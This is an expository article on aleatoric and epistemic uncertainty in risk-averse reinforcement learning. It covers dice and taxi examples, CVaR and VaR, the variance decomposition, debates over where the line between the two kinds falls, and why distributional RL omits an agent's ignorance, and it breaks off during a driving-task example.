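# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in risk-averse agents

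## Randomness, ignorance and the measurement of risk

A risk-averse agent is a decision-maker, usually a computer program, that gives up some average performance to protect against bad outcomes. To do this, it needs a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Outcomes can be uncertain because the world is random, so the same action can lead to different results. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, after *alea*, the Latin word for a die. Outcomes can also be uncertain because the agent has seen too little of the world to know the odds. This is called epistemic uncertainty, after the Greek word for knowledge. Both terms came to machine learning from work on mechanical modelling, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards, the two usually occur together, and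 a method that protects against one can leave the agent exposed to the other.

### Two dice

Suppose a gambler may roll a die once. The gambler loses 50 points on a six and gains 10 on any other face. If the gambler knows the die is fair, then the chance of a six is one in six, the average result is zero, and no amount of practice will improve the forecast.

The fair die could be replaced with one picked at random from a crooked workshop, where half the dice never show a six and the other half, which look identical, show one a third of the time. The chance of a six on the first roll is still one in six (half of a third), so a gambler who gets only one roll has no reason to prefer either die. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, likewise concedes that the source of uncertainty might not matter to an agent that must simply decide.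 The difference matters once the gambler can watch a few rolls first. The gambler learns nothing from watching the fair die, but a single six from the workshop die proves that it is the kind that shows sixes, while ten rolls without a six cut the probability of that from 50 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the environment's probabilities exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which probabilities, or which environment, the agent faces. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, illustrates the distinction with a biased coin. As flips accumulate, the estimate of the coin's bias approaches the true value, but the flips remain just as random. These definitions are provisional because, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023)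 points out, someone who could measure every force acting on a die would call the roll deterministic.

A stated probability does not show whether the uncertainty behind it is aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey uses an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may give 20 per cent as an uncertain best guess based on little data. The 20 per cent forecast is the one that more data could overturn, even though it sounds more confident.

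Ignorance can also be dangerous where nothing is random. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk among them, so they proposed their own. They define a domain risk as one that requires randomness, where the same action in the same place can turn out well or badly. An exploration risk is a bad event in a part of the environment that the agent does not yet know well. Their example is a hole in a fully deterministic world, which an inexperienced agent may fall into but an agent with enough experience will always avoid.

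### Environments, policies and beliefs

Dice have no memory and offer no choices, so most problems need a richer model. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards:

M = (S, A, T, R)

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automated taxi that can serve as an illustration. Let the state be the junction where the taxi stands and the action the road it takes next. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward for each step is minus the number of minutes it took. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action for each state, π(s) = a. The return is the total reward of one run:

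G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H

Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor. For the taxi, the return is minus the length of the journey, so −12 is good and −60 is terrible. Traffic lights and pedestrians make the return vary even when the policy and the traffic stay the same. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return in a given environment.

Lights and pedestrians are the taxi's aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic uncertainty concerns the day's traffic, which it does not know in the morning and learns by driving. A Bayesian agent represents such ignorance as a probability distribution over candidate environments. It starts with a prior, and after a history h of observations it obtains the posterior by Bayes' rule:

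P(T | h) ∝ P(h | T) × P(T)

A candidate gains weight in proportion to how well it predicted what happened. The figure of 1.7 per cent for the crooked die comes from this rule. Ten rolls without a six are certain with a die that never shows one, but have probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017, with the crooked die. A common alternative is a point-estimate model, in which the agent fits a single environment to its data and then treats it as the truth.

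Computing an exact posterior is impractical for large neural networks, so researchers often train an ensemble of models on the same problem and use the differences between their predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (2023) explains the idea with three models of a die. If all three spread their probability evenly over the faces, their predictions agree and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each model puts all its probability on a different face, the uncertainty is epistemic. Agreement is weak evidence of knowledge, though, if nothing in the training made the models differ. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble for self-driving cars at junctions without signals. To reduce the risk of false agreement, they train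 each member on its own random share of the recorded experience and give each a fixed, untrained network that shifts its predictions in a different direction.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

An agent that compares policies by more than their average returns needs a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number. Suppose the taxi's route through the city centre has ten equally likely journey times: 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 35 and 60 minutes. Its expected return is −22. A ring road always takes 25 minutes, so its return is always −25. An agent that maximises expected return drives through the centre, even though one trip in ten takes an hour.

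The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value z for which the probability of a return of z or worse reaches α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Formally it averages all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

For the route through the centre the two measures come out as follows.

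| Level α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −60 | −60 |
| 0.2 | −35 | −47.5 |
| 0.25 | −20 | −42 |
| 0.5 | −17 | −30 |
| 1 | −12 | −22 |

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expectation, and smaller values of α make the agent more risk-averse. An agent that averages over the worst half of journeys, or any smaller fraction, takes the ring road, because −25 is higher than −30.

The row for 0.25 needs some care. A quarter of ten outcomes is two and a half, so the calculation takes the two worst journeys whole and half of the third: (0.1 × −60 + 0.1 × −35 + 0.05 × −20) / 0.25 = −42. A tempting shortcut is to average every return at or below the VaR. That would count the 20-minute journey in full and give −38.3. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, trace a good deal of confusion in finance to definitions that agree for continuous distributions and come apart for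 discrete ones like this. (Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, and finance usually writes it for losses, with the sign reversed.)

The same paper explains why VaR alone is a poor guide to safety. VaR shows where the bad tail begins, but not how bad it gets. If the 60-minute journey became a 600-minute one, the VaR at 0.2 would still be −35, while the CVaR would fall from −47.5 to −317.5. VaR can also penalise diversification. If two bonds each have a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 and never default together, each has a VaR of zero at α = 0.05. A portfolio of both has an 8 per cent chance of losing 100, so its VaR is −100. CVaR is −80 for each bond and −100 for the pair, so the pair is no worse than the sum of its parts.

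An agent that acts over many steps can apply the risk measure once to the total cost or again at each step. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compares the two on a two-step chain with four equally likely endings, the worst two of which cost 2 and 4. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total cost is 3. Applying CVaR at each step counts only the worse half of the transitions each time and gives 4. This step-by-step version compounds caution and is harder to interpret. Here, CVaR means CVaR of the total return unless a method specifies otherwise.

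### The same number as a worst case

CVaR has a second expression, its dual form, which looks at first like a different idea:

CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], over all weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

CVaR is the lowest expected return that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The opponent may raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. With α = 0.2, the cap is a factor of five. The opponent raises the probabilities of the 60-minute and 35-minute journeys from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which reduces the other eight to zero and gives an expected return of −47.5, the figure in the table.

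Rigter and colleagues recount that earlier work used the dual form to interpret CVaR either as aversion to the randomness of an environment or as robustness to errors in the agent's model of it. The dual form protects against a model that underestimates the probability of a danger by a bounded factor. It gives no protection against a model that omits the danger, because reweighting only multiplies the model's probabilities, and a collision with zero probability stays at zero however small α becomes.

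### Dividing the variance

CVaR measures how bad the tail is. To measure how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, researchers usually start from the law of total variance. Let Z be the return and let M be the unknown model of the environment:

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | M)] + Var(E[Z | M])

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, spell out which term is which. In E[Var(Z | M)], each candidate model has its own spread of outcomes, and the term averages those spreads. It is the aleatoric part, because the spread within a model would be there even if the agent knew that model to be true. In Var(E[Z | M]), each model contributes only its mean, and the term measures how far the means lie apart. That part is epistemic, and it vanishes when a single candidate remains. (Other splits of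 the same total exist; *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses one.)

The crooked die has two equally probable candidate models. One never shows a six, so it pays 10 every time, with mean 10 and variance 0. The other, a bad die, has mean −10 and variance 60² × 1/3 × 2/3 = 800. The aleatoric term is the average of the two variances, which is 400. The epistemic term is the variance of the two means, which is 100, so the total is 500. The fair die also has a variance of 500, all of it aleatoric, so an agent that recorded only the total would find the two gambles identical.

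Learning can increase the total. If the crooked die shows a six on the first roll, the epistemic term drops from 100 to zero, but the total rises from 500 to 800 because the gambler is now certain that the die is bad.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the usefulness of the split, using a version based on entropy instead of variance. In one toy problem they drew 750 data points, with density and noise that varied by region. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, but the total failed to pick out those regions. The terms are harder to obtain for real models than for dice. The usual method is to draw sample models from the posterior, but *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this can take too much computation to be practical, or be impossible when a model defines its posterior only implicitly.

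Variance is a poor objective for a cautious agent because it counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Rigter notes that an agent that subtracts variance from its average outcome can rate a policy lower after every outcome improves, if the improvements are uneven enough. Variance is therefore useful for telling aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart, but CVaR or a similar measure is better for choosing a policy.

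### What goes into the risk measure

The definition of CVaR does not specify where the distribution comes from. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated driving task in which the choice of distribution can determine whether the agent crashes. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27 per cent of drives, while a longer detour is safe. The agent plans from a fixed set of recorded observations. One version estimates each cell's crash probability from the record and then optimises CVaR. If the record contains no crash, the estimate is zero, the distribution has no bad tail, and the agent takes the short route despite being risk-averse. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about one time in ten, so with five observations of each cell, roughly one dataset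 in five would contain no crash. Another version keeps a range of crash probabilities that are consistent with the data and guards against the worst of them, and it never crashed, however few observations it had.

The gambler who has watched the crooked die for ten rolls without a six is in the same position. The die that best fits those rolls never shows a six, and under that point estimate the CVaR at α = 0.1 is +10, the gamble's best possible outcome. If the gambler instead weights the two candidate dice by their posterior probabilities, the probability of a six is about 0.6 per cent and the CVaR is 6.6. Under the bad die alone, the CVaR is −50. The data, the risk measure and α are the same in all three calculations, so the differences come from which distribution the risk measure takes as its input.

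## Whether the line is fixed by the world or by the model

An agent can know a die's exact odds only if the die has exact odds, and people who work on uncertainty disagree about whether it does. The disagreement is much older than machine learning. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, historians used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for two rival ideas of probability from the period between Pascal and Laplace. The aleatoric idea was that a probability is the stable frequency of an event, and the epistemic idea was that it is a degree of belief. The words later came to mean two parts of a single uncertainty.

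### Engineers, Bayesians and physicists

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, discuss the models engineers use to analyse risk and reliability. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. On this view, the modeller draws the line. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, explain that modellers then use the labels to tell colleagues which uncertainties they mean to reduce, and that an uncertainty changes category when somebody thinks of a new way to investigate it. Engineers still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider it critical to model both kinds accurately, and add that the two often interact.

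Subjective Bayesians, among them Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, go further and hold that every probability expresses somebody's state of knowledge, including the one in six of a fair die. De Finetti still recovered something very like the distinction between chance and ignorance. Suppose a gambler believes that the order of the rolls carries no information. De Finetti proved that the gambler's beliefs about an endless series of rolls then have the same form as those of somebody who thinks the die has a fixed but unknown chance of a six. Chance and ignorance now differ in how the gambler responds to evidence. After rolling one six, the gambler still gives the next six a probability of one in six if the die is fair, but doubles it to one in three if the die comes from the crooked workshop.

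An agent's beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong, which matters if its safety depends on them. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) work in the subjective tradition, where the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under the agent's own beliefs. They stress that this action can turn out badly if those beliefs do not match reality.

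The best argument for randomness in the world itself comes from physics. One of two identical radioactive atoms may decay today and the other in a century, and in standard quantum mechanics no measurement could have shown beforehand which would decay first. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use such cases to limit the engineers' view. A richer model could make a die roll predictable, but not the decay. This conclusion would hold even if the universe were deterministic. David Bohm's 1952 version of quantum mechanics is deterministic, but it yields the same probabilities and gives an experimenter no way to make better predictions.

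An agent can also be ignorant about a quantum process. As a physicist counts more decays, the error bar on the decay rate shrinks, and Haußmann and colleagues class this uncertainty about the rate as epistemic. But few of the hazards a taxi meets resemble radioactive decay, so the quantum case doesn't settle the dispute over most everyday randomness.

### A coin toss with and without the launch

A coin tossed upward from heads at 2.45 metres per second falls back to the same height half a second later. If it spins at 20 turns per second, it completes ten turns and lands heads up, but at 21 it completes ten and a half and lands tails up.

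A model that sees only the results of past coin tosses can predict the next one with no better than 50 per cent accuracy, even after a million more results. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance is 0.25, and for this model all of it is aleatoric. A model that also receives the exact speed and spin, and knows the mechanics, predicts every toss, so its variance is zero. A crude sensor might allow a model to predict nine tosses in ten correctly. The remaining variance would then be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the sensor's readings would explain the other 0.16.

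Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, use a coin toss to argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a clear meaning only within a particular model. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* likewise defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to the chosen inputs. It is Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome Y given the inputs x, and all other uncertainty is epistemic. Changing the inputs therefore changes the amount of aleatoric uncertainty. But once somebody has chosen the inputs and the way of tossing, the frequency of heads for each input, and with it the amount of aleatoric uncertainty, is a physical fact that a modeller can be wrong about.

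### A pedestrian and a new sensor

The automated taxi is in the same situation at a crossing. Suppose its camera detects only whether somebody is standing at the kerb, and 30 per cent of the people standing there step into the road. After ten thousand encounters, the taxi can estimate that figure to within about a percentage point. The remaining variance in whether a given person steps out, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, looks like pure chance.

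Then an engineer fits a sensor that detects whether the person is watching the traffic. Half the people are watching, and 5 per cent of them step out, compared with 55 per cent of those who are not watching. The variance within the two groups averages 0.1475, and the difference between the groups accounts for the other 0.0625.

On the day of the installation, though, the taxi has not yet learned what the new reading means. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the inattentive people are the ones who step out 55 per cent of the time and that the attentive people are. Its forecast for each pedestrian is still 30 per cent, with a total variance of 0.21. But the sensor has made 0.0625 of that variance epistemic, because that part now depends on which hypothesis is true, and the taxi can find that out by driving.

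In a Markov decision process, this means changing what the state records. If the state records only that somebody is at the kerb, the transition function contains a single probability of 30 per cent. If it also records where the person is looking, the function contains two probabilities, and the taxi has to learn both. The designer usually chooses what the state records before learning begins, and that choice limits how much of the uncertainty the agent can treat as ignorance.

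Young (2026) gives an extreme example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit and the outcome are independent flips of a fair coin, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing the hidden bit would not help the agent predict the outcome, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. After the reading, knowing the hidden bit would reveal the outcome, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, even though the agent is exactly as unsure of the outcome as it was before.

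### Irreducible by what?

The usual definition, given in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is that epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part of the total uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible part. The definition does not specify what may be used to reduce uncertainty. On a narrow reading, uncertainty is irreducible if more data of the same kind would not reduce it. On a wide reading, it is irreducible only if no data, measurement or model of any kind would. Uncertainty about a coin toss with an unknown launch is therefore irreducible on the narrow reading but reducible on the wide one.

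Model misspecification leads to the same split. A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to curved data. Even with unlimited data, the best line misses the curve. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some researchers count the remaining error as aleatoric because more data would not remove it within that model class. Others count it as epistemic because a curved model would remove it. Haußmann and colleagues take the second view.

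Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, found that many researchers leave misspecification out of their estimates. In their example, a learner uses a single bell curve to predict a car's path where a road forks. To put numbers on it, suppose half the drivers pass two metres to the left of the divider and half pass two metres to the right. The best-fitting bell curve peaks at the divider, so a car that steers for the average goes straight between the lanes. The curve has a standard deviation of two metres, which places about 20 per cent of cars within half a metre of the divider, where nobody drove.

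More data makes the learner surer of this curve. An ensemble of such learners would agree on it, so their disagreement would give no warning. The remedy is a larger class of models, but Kato and colleagues note that a larger class also makes the best model harder to find, and that a new class which does not contain the old one may be further from the truth. They leave open how to measure misspecification in practice. (An environment outside every candidate model is the extreme case.)

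More data can also fail to reduce uncertainty when the model class is adequate. Young imagines two places. Outcomes at the first are fair coin flips. Every outcome at the second equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The agent collects all its data at the first place and must then predict the outcome at the second. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden bit would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Here it is one bit, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic by this measure. A single observation at the second place would remove this uncertainty, but no number of coin flips reduces it, so on the narrow reading it cannot be epistemic.

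Young concludes that the narrow definition and the usual measure contradict each other, and proposes three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. A taxi that has driven only on dry roads has the third kind about braking on ice.

Rare visits to the place with the hidden bit are not much better than none. If one observation in a thousand comes from there, an agent with a hundred observations has only about a 10 per cent chance of having seen it. More data from elsewhere can even increase the measured epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's simulations, a curve-fitting problem in which the data could not reveal the hidden variable, the epistemic term rose by about a quarter as the sample grew from 2 to 32 points.

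| Uncertainty about | Does more of the same data reduce it? | Does anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Which workshop die the gambler holds | Yes | Yes, a look at the workshop's records |
| A coin toss with an unknown launch | No | Yes, a measurement of the launch |
| A curve, given only straight-line models | No | Yes, a richer class of models |
| The outcome at a place the agent never visits | No | Yes, a visit |
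| When a single atom will decay | No | No, in standard quantum mechanics |

The two readings give the same classification for the die and the atom, but different ones for the coin, the curve and the unvisited place. Most practical disputes concern cases like the last three.

### How much ignorance is there?

Researchers can agree on the model and the data and still disagree about the amount of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought and show how they conflict in a small example. After training, a learner is left with two plausible models, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never happens. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, because these two contradict each other completely, but it is close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models, because only two remain. Kirchhof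 and colleagues trace the second definition to a 2023 paper by Wimmer and colleagues, who criticised entropy-based measures and proposed axioms under which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of possible models shrinks.

The variance split gives the same answer as the disagreement view. The learner with two possibilities left has an epistemic variance of 0.25, while a learner that has ruled out nothing and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible has an epistemic variance of only 0.083. Both results make sense because the size of a possible mistake is separate from the effort needed to prevent it. The learner with two possibilities may be completely wrong about the next event, but one observation will rule out one of them. The learner that has ruled out nothing can make only a vague forecast and will need many observations to make it more precise.

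The epistemic share of the variance is the share that data will remove on average over everything the learner considers possible, and it may be far off for the learner's actual environment. The learner that has ruled out nothing has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.083 is epistemic and 0.167 aleatoric, so data will remove a third of the total on average. Data will remove all of the variance if the event in fact always happens, and none of it if the event happens half the time.

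Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the aleatoric term in the entropy-based split is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate when there is little data. They showed large errors even in simple problems where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly. They also object that researchers use "aleatoric" for several other quantities, including the randomness of the training data and of the test data, which need not match the model's long-run uncertainty or each other.

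Their own proposal defines uncertainty in terms of the decision an agent faces. The agent first assigns a loss to each possible mistake, and its uncertainty is then the loss it expects from its best available action. This equals the variance for a point forecast with squared-error loss, and the entropy for a probability forecast with logarithmic loss. Two agents with the same beliefs but different losses can therefore measure their uncertainty differently without either being mistaken.

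There is also evidence that methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Estimates this closely correlated give an agent little help in telling noise from ignorance, however good the definitions are.

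### Agents that can ask questions

The line is especially unstable for language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and talks to people. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The agent cannot resolve the ambiguity from the question alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. If the user does not know, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again.

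Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit such agents. They want researchers to study incomplete requests, follow-up questions and ways to explain in words what remains uncertain. They accept that the two terms are useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label, if authors define them precisely.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would rather keep the word "epistemic" and extend it to any uncertainty that the available experiments can reduce. Asking the user a question or looking up a document counts as an experiment. They criticise earlier work by Hou and colleagues, who measured how much a clarification would reduce a model's uncertainty but called that quantity aleatoric.

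Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, keep the aleatoric and epistemic categories and add three more. Their taxonomy covers 120 papers and matches each source of uncertainty with a response. An ambiguous request calls for clarification, and missing knowledge calls for a search or for handing the decision to someone else. The added categories are unreliable tools, which the agent can query again or check against another source; errors that build up over many steps, which call for a new plan; and false agreement among several agents, which calls for weighing their claims. Tools blur the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because noise in a search result is aleatoric when the agent reads it, but a second search may reduce it.

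Lin and colleagues also identify a problem with applying the entropy split to a single language model. Using only one set of parameters treats the best-fitting parameters as the true ones. There is then no disagreement between models, so the epistemic term is zero and all the uncertainty counts as noise, even where the model lacks the relevant fact.

### What a movable line can still do

A line that moves with the model can still guide action, because an agent can use it to judge whether gathering data would help. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* cites work by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) on active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples a person should label next. Choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by total entropy, and choosing examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Bickford Smith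 and colleagues also found that selecting data by the epistemic term of the entropy split worked better than selecting by total entropy, although the epistemic term was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty data would eventually remove. They suggest that it comes closer to measuring how much a model will learn from the next observation, which is what matters when choosing that observation.

They argue that the amount of reducible uncertainty is well defined once someone specifies the loss function, the learning method and how data is gathered. For the taxi, with squared error as the loss and full learning from experience, the reducible amount at the crossing is 0.0625 with the new sensor and almost zero with the old camera.

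This defence concedes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends partly on the means available, so two agents with different sensors can label their uncertainty about the same pedestrian differently and both be right. Young expects many researchers to accept this and say that they only ever meant "reducible in principle, by some data", but replies that they build systems on the narrow reading anyway. A program that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of its usual data will waste its effort if only a different kind of data would help, and it cannot work out which kind it needs from a single epistemic score.

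Labelling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic may also make no difference to a decision. Analysts at PNNL, a US national laboratory, set out to test this in a safety study by moving uncertainties from one category to the other and checking whether the study's findings changed. If the findings stay the same, a dispute over the label does not matter for that decision.

Tying the distinction to data-gathering creates a problem for risk-averse agents, though. An agent with a fixed record and a single decision to make cannot run experiments, so on Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition, taken literally, it has no epistemic uncertainty. Yet the agents in Löhr and colleagues' driving simulation had only a fixed record to plan from, and ignorance still mattered to them. Such an agent needs to know how much its prospects differ between the environments consistent with its evidence. Its attitude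 to those differences, which economists call ambiguity aversion, can change its choice even when it cannot learn more.

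## Why a learned return distribution leaves out the agent's ignorance

Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole distribution of its return instead of only the average, and a risk-averse agent can use this prediction to compute the CVaR of each action. The predicted distribution describes how much returns vary within one environment. It doesn't show how much the return depends on which environment the agent is in, or how much evidence the prediction is based on.

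### The distributional Bellman equation

The return from one state is the next reward plus the return from the state that follows. The same relation holds for whole distributions, where it is called the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, R is the next reward, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. The sign =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution.

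Suppose the taxi spends five minutes on its first road, and a diversion then sends it to one of two junctions with equal probability. From one junction, the rest of the journey always takes 10 minutes. From the other, it takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability. Without discounting, the return from the start is −15 with probability 3/4 and −35 with probability 1/4.

The agent starts with a guess for every state and applies the equation repeatedly. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) builds on an earlier proof that each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of guesses to at most γ times its previous size. The distance is the average gap between matching quantiles, measured at the state and action where that gap is largest. All guesses therefore converge to the policy's true return distribution in that environment.

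### Quantiles and their loss

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so Dabney and colleagues approximate it with N evenly spaced quantiles. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, takes the state as input and outputs N numbers for each action. With N = 10, these numbers estimate the 5 per cent quantile, the 15 per cent quantile and so on up to 95 per cent. The network learns them by minimising the quantile loss:

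ρ_τ(u) = u × (τ − 1[u < 0]), with u = z − θ

In this formula z is a sampled return, θ is the network's estimate of the τ-quantile, and 1[u < 0] equals 1 if the return fell below the estimate and 0 otherwise. Each point of error costs τ if the estimate was too low and 1 − τ if it was too high. (Dabney and colleagues swap these two weights in their prose, but their formula is the one given here.)

The estimate of the 10 per cent quantile rises by 0.1 of a step after each return above it and falls by 0.9 of a step after each return below it. These changes cancel out when one return in ten is below the estimate, as the definition of a 10 per cent quantile requires.

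*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agent can learn without waiting for a complete return z. The agent substitutes r + γθ′ for z, where r is the reward just received and θ′ is one of its own estimated quantiles for the next state. This speeds up learning but also spreads errors about one state to the states that lead to it.

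To estimate the CVaR at level α, the agent averages the lowest αN quantiles. For the taxi's route through the centre, ten perfectly trained outputs would be the ten returns from −60 to −12. The lowest two average −47.5, which is the CVaR at α = 0.2. The number of outputs limits how far into the tail the estimate reaches. Dabney and colleagues used 200 outputs for Atari games, so the lowest estimated the 0.25 per cent quantile. A crash that happens once in 500 drives (0.2 per cent) would not appear in any of the 200 outputs, even after perfect training.

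QR-DQN chose the action with the highest mean return, so it was not risk-averse. Dabney and colleagues judged it by its game scores. Its median score over 57 games was 211 per cent of a human baseline, compared with 178 per cent for C51, an earlier distributional method. These scores are evidence that predicting distributions helps an agent learn, but not that the predicted tails are accurate.

### What unlimited data would teach

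Rowland and colleagues list everything that makes the return random: the policy's choice of actions, the transitions between states, and the rewards. All of these are aleatoric. Dabney and colleagues state that the return distribution is not designed to capture "parametric uncertainty", their term for uncertainty in the agent's estimates.

Rowland and colleagues proved that quantile learning converges with probability 1 when it stores a separate entry for each state instead of using a neural network. It may have several end points, because some distributions have more than one valid value for a quantile, but each end point approximates the return distribution of the single environment that supplied the data.

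Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, showed that with well-chosen step sizes, the error in the learned quantiles after T updates shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so four times as much data halves it. Their proof assumes that a simulator supplies a fresh sample from every state at every update. A taxi gets samples only from the roads it drives, and a risk-averse taxi may hardly ever drive the ones it most needs to learn about. The error bound also comes from mathematical analysis of the algorithm, while the agent itself outputs only a list of quantiles without error bars.

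The quantile estimates that minimise the quantile loss depend on the proportions of outcomes in the data, not on the number of observations. Suppose the taxi has driven one road 10,000 times and another three times, and every trip took 25 minutes. The estimates that minimise the loss are −25 for every quantile of both roads, so the CVaR is −25 for both at every α. Copying each observation a thousand times would multiply the total loss by a thousand but leave its minimum in the same place.

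### What the spread contains before then

A neural network trained on three samples from a road will rarely output exactly −25 for every quantile, because its outputs also depend on its random starting weights, what it has learned about other roads, and how long it has trained. The quantiles usually have some spread, and a designer might hope this spread reflects the agent's ignorance.

The spread of a learned return distribution reflects some of the agent's ignorance, but unreliably. Suppose a road always takes 25 minutes, and a poorly trained network with four outputs predicts returns of −31, −27, −22 and −20. The mean is correct, but the CVaR at α = 0.25 is −31, which indicates a risk that does not exist. Another network might output −10 four times, which gives no spread even though every output is wrong by 15 minutes.

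If each of a network's N quantile outputs has an independent error with variance σ², the expected variance across the quantiles is the true variance plus (1 − 1/N)σ². An error that shifts all the quantiles equally does not change their variance. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this point by treating the trained network as one draw from a posterior over networks. It proves that the variance of the network's quantiles is a biased estimate of the aleatoric variance until that posterior has narrowed to a single answer.

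Dabney later co-wrote *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee et al., 2025), which reaches a similar conclusion. He and his colleagues say that distributional learning alone offers no natural way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, although the learned variance will eventually converge to the aleatoric part. They estimate the epistemic part with an ensemble of return distributions.

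### A hazard with a clean record

In Löhr and colleagues' driving task, the CVaR agent with point estimates took the dangerous short route when its record contained no crash. The agent planned from counts and used no neural network, so poor training cannot explain this choice.

Each step subtracts 1 point, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The short route takes 8 steps and returns 20.4 on average, with a crash probability of exactly 0.1 in each of its three hazard cells. The detour takes 26 steps and always returns 14.

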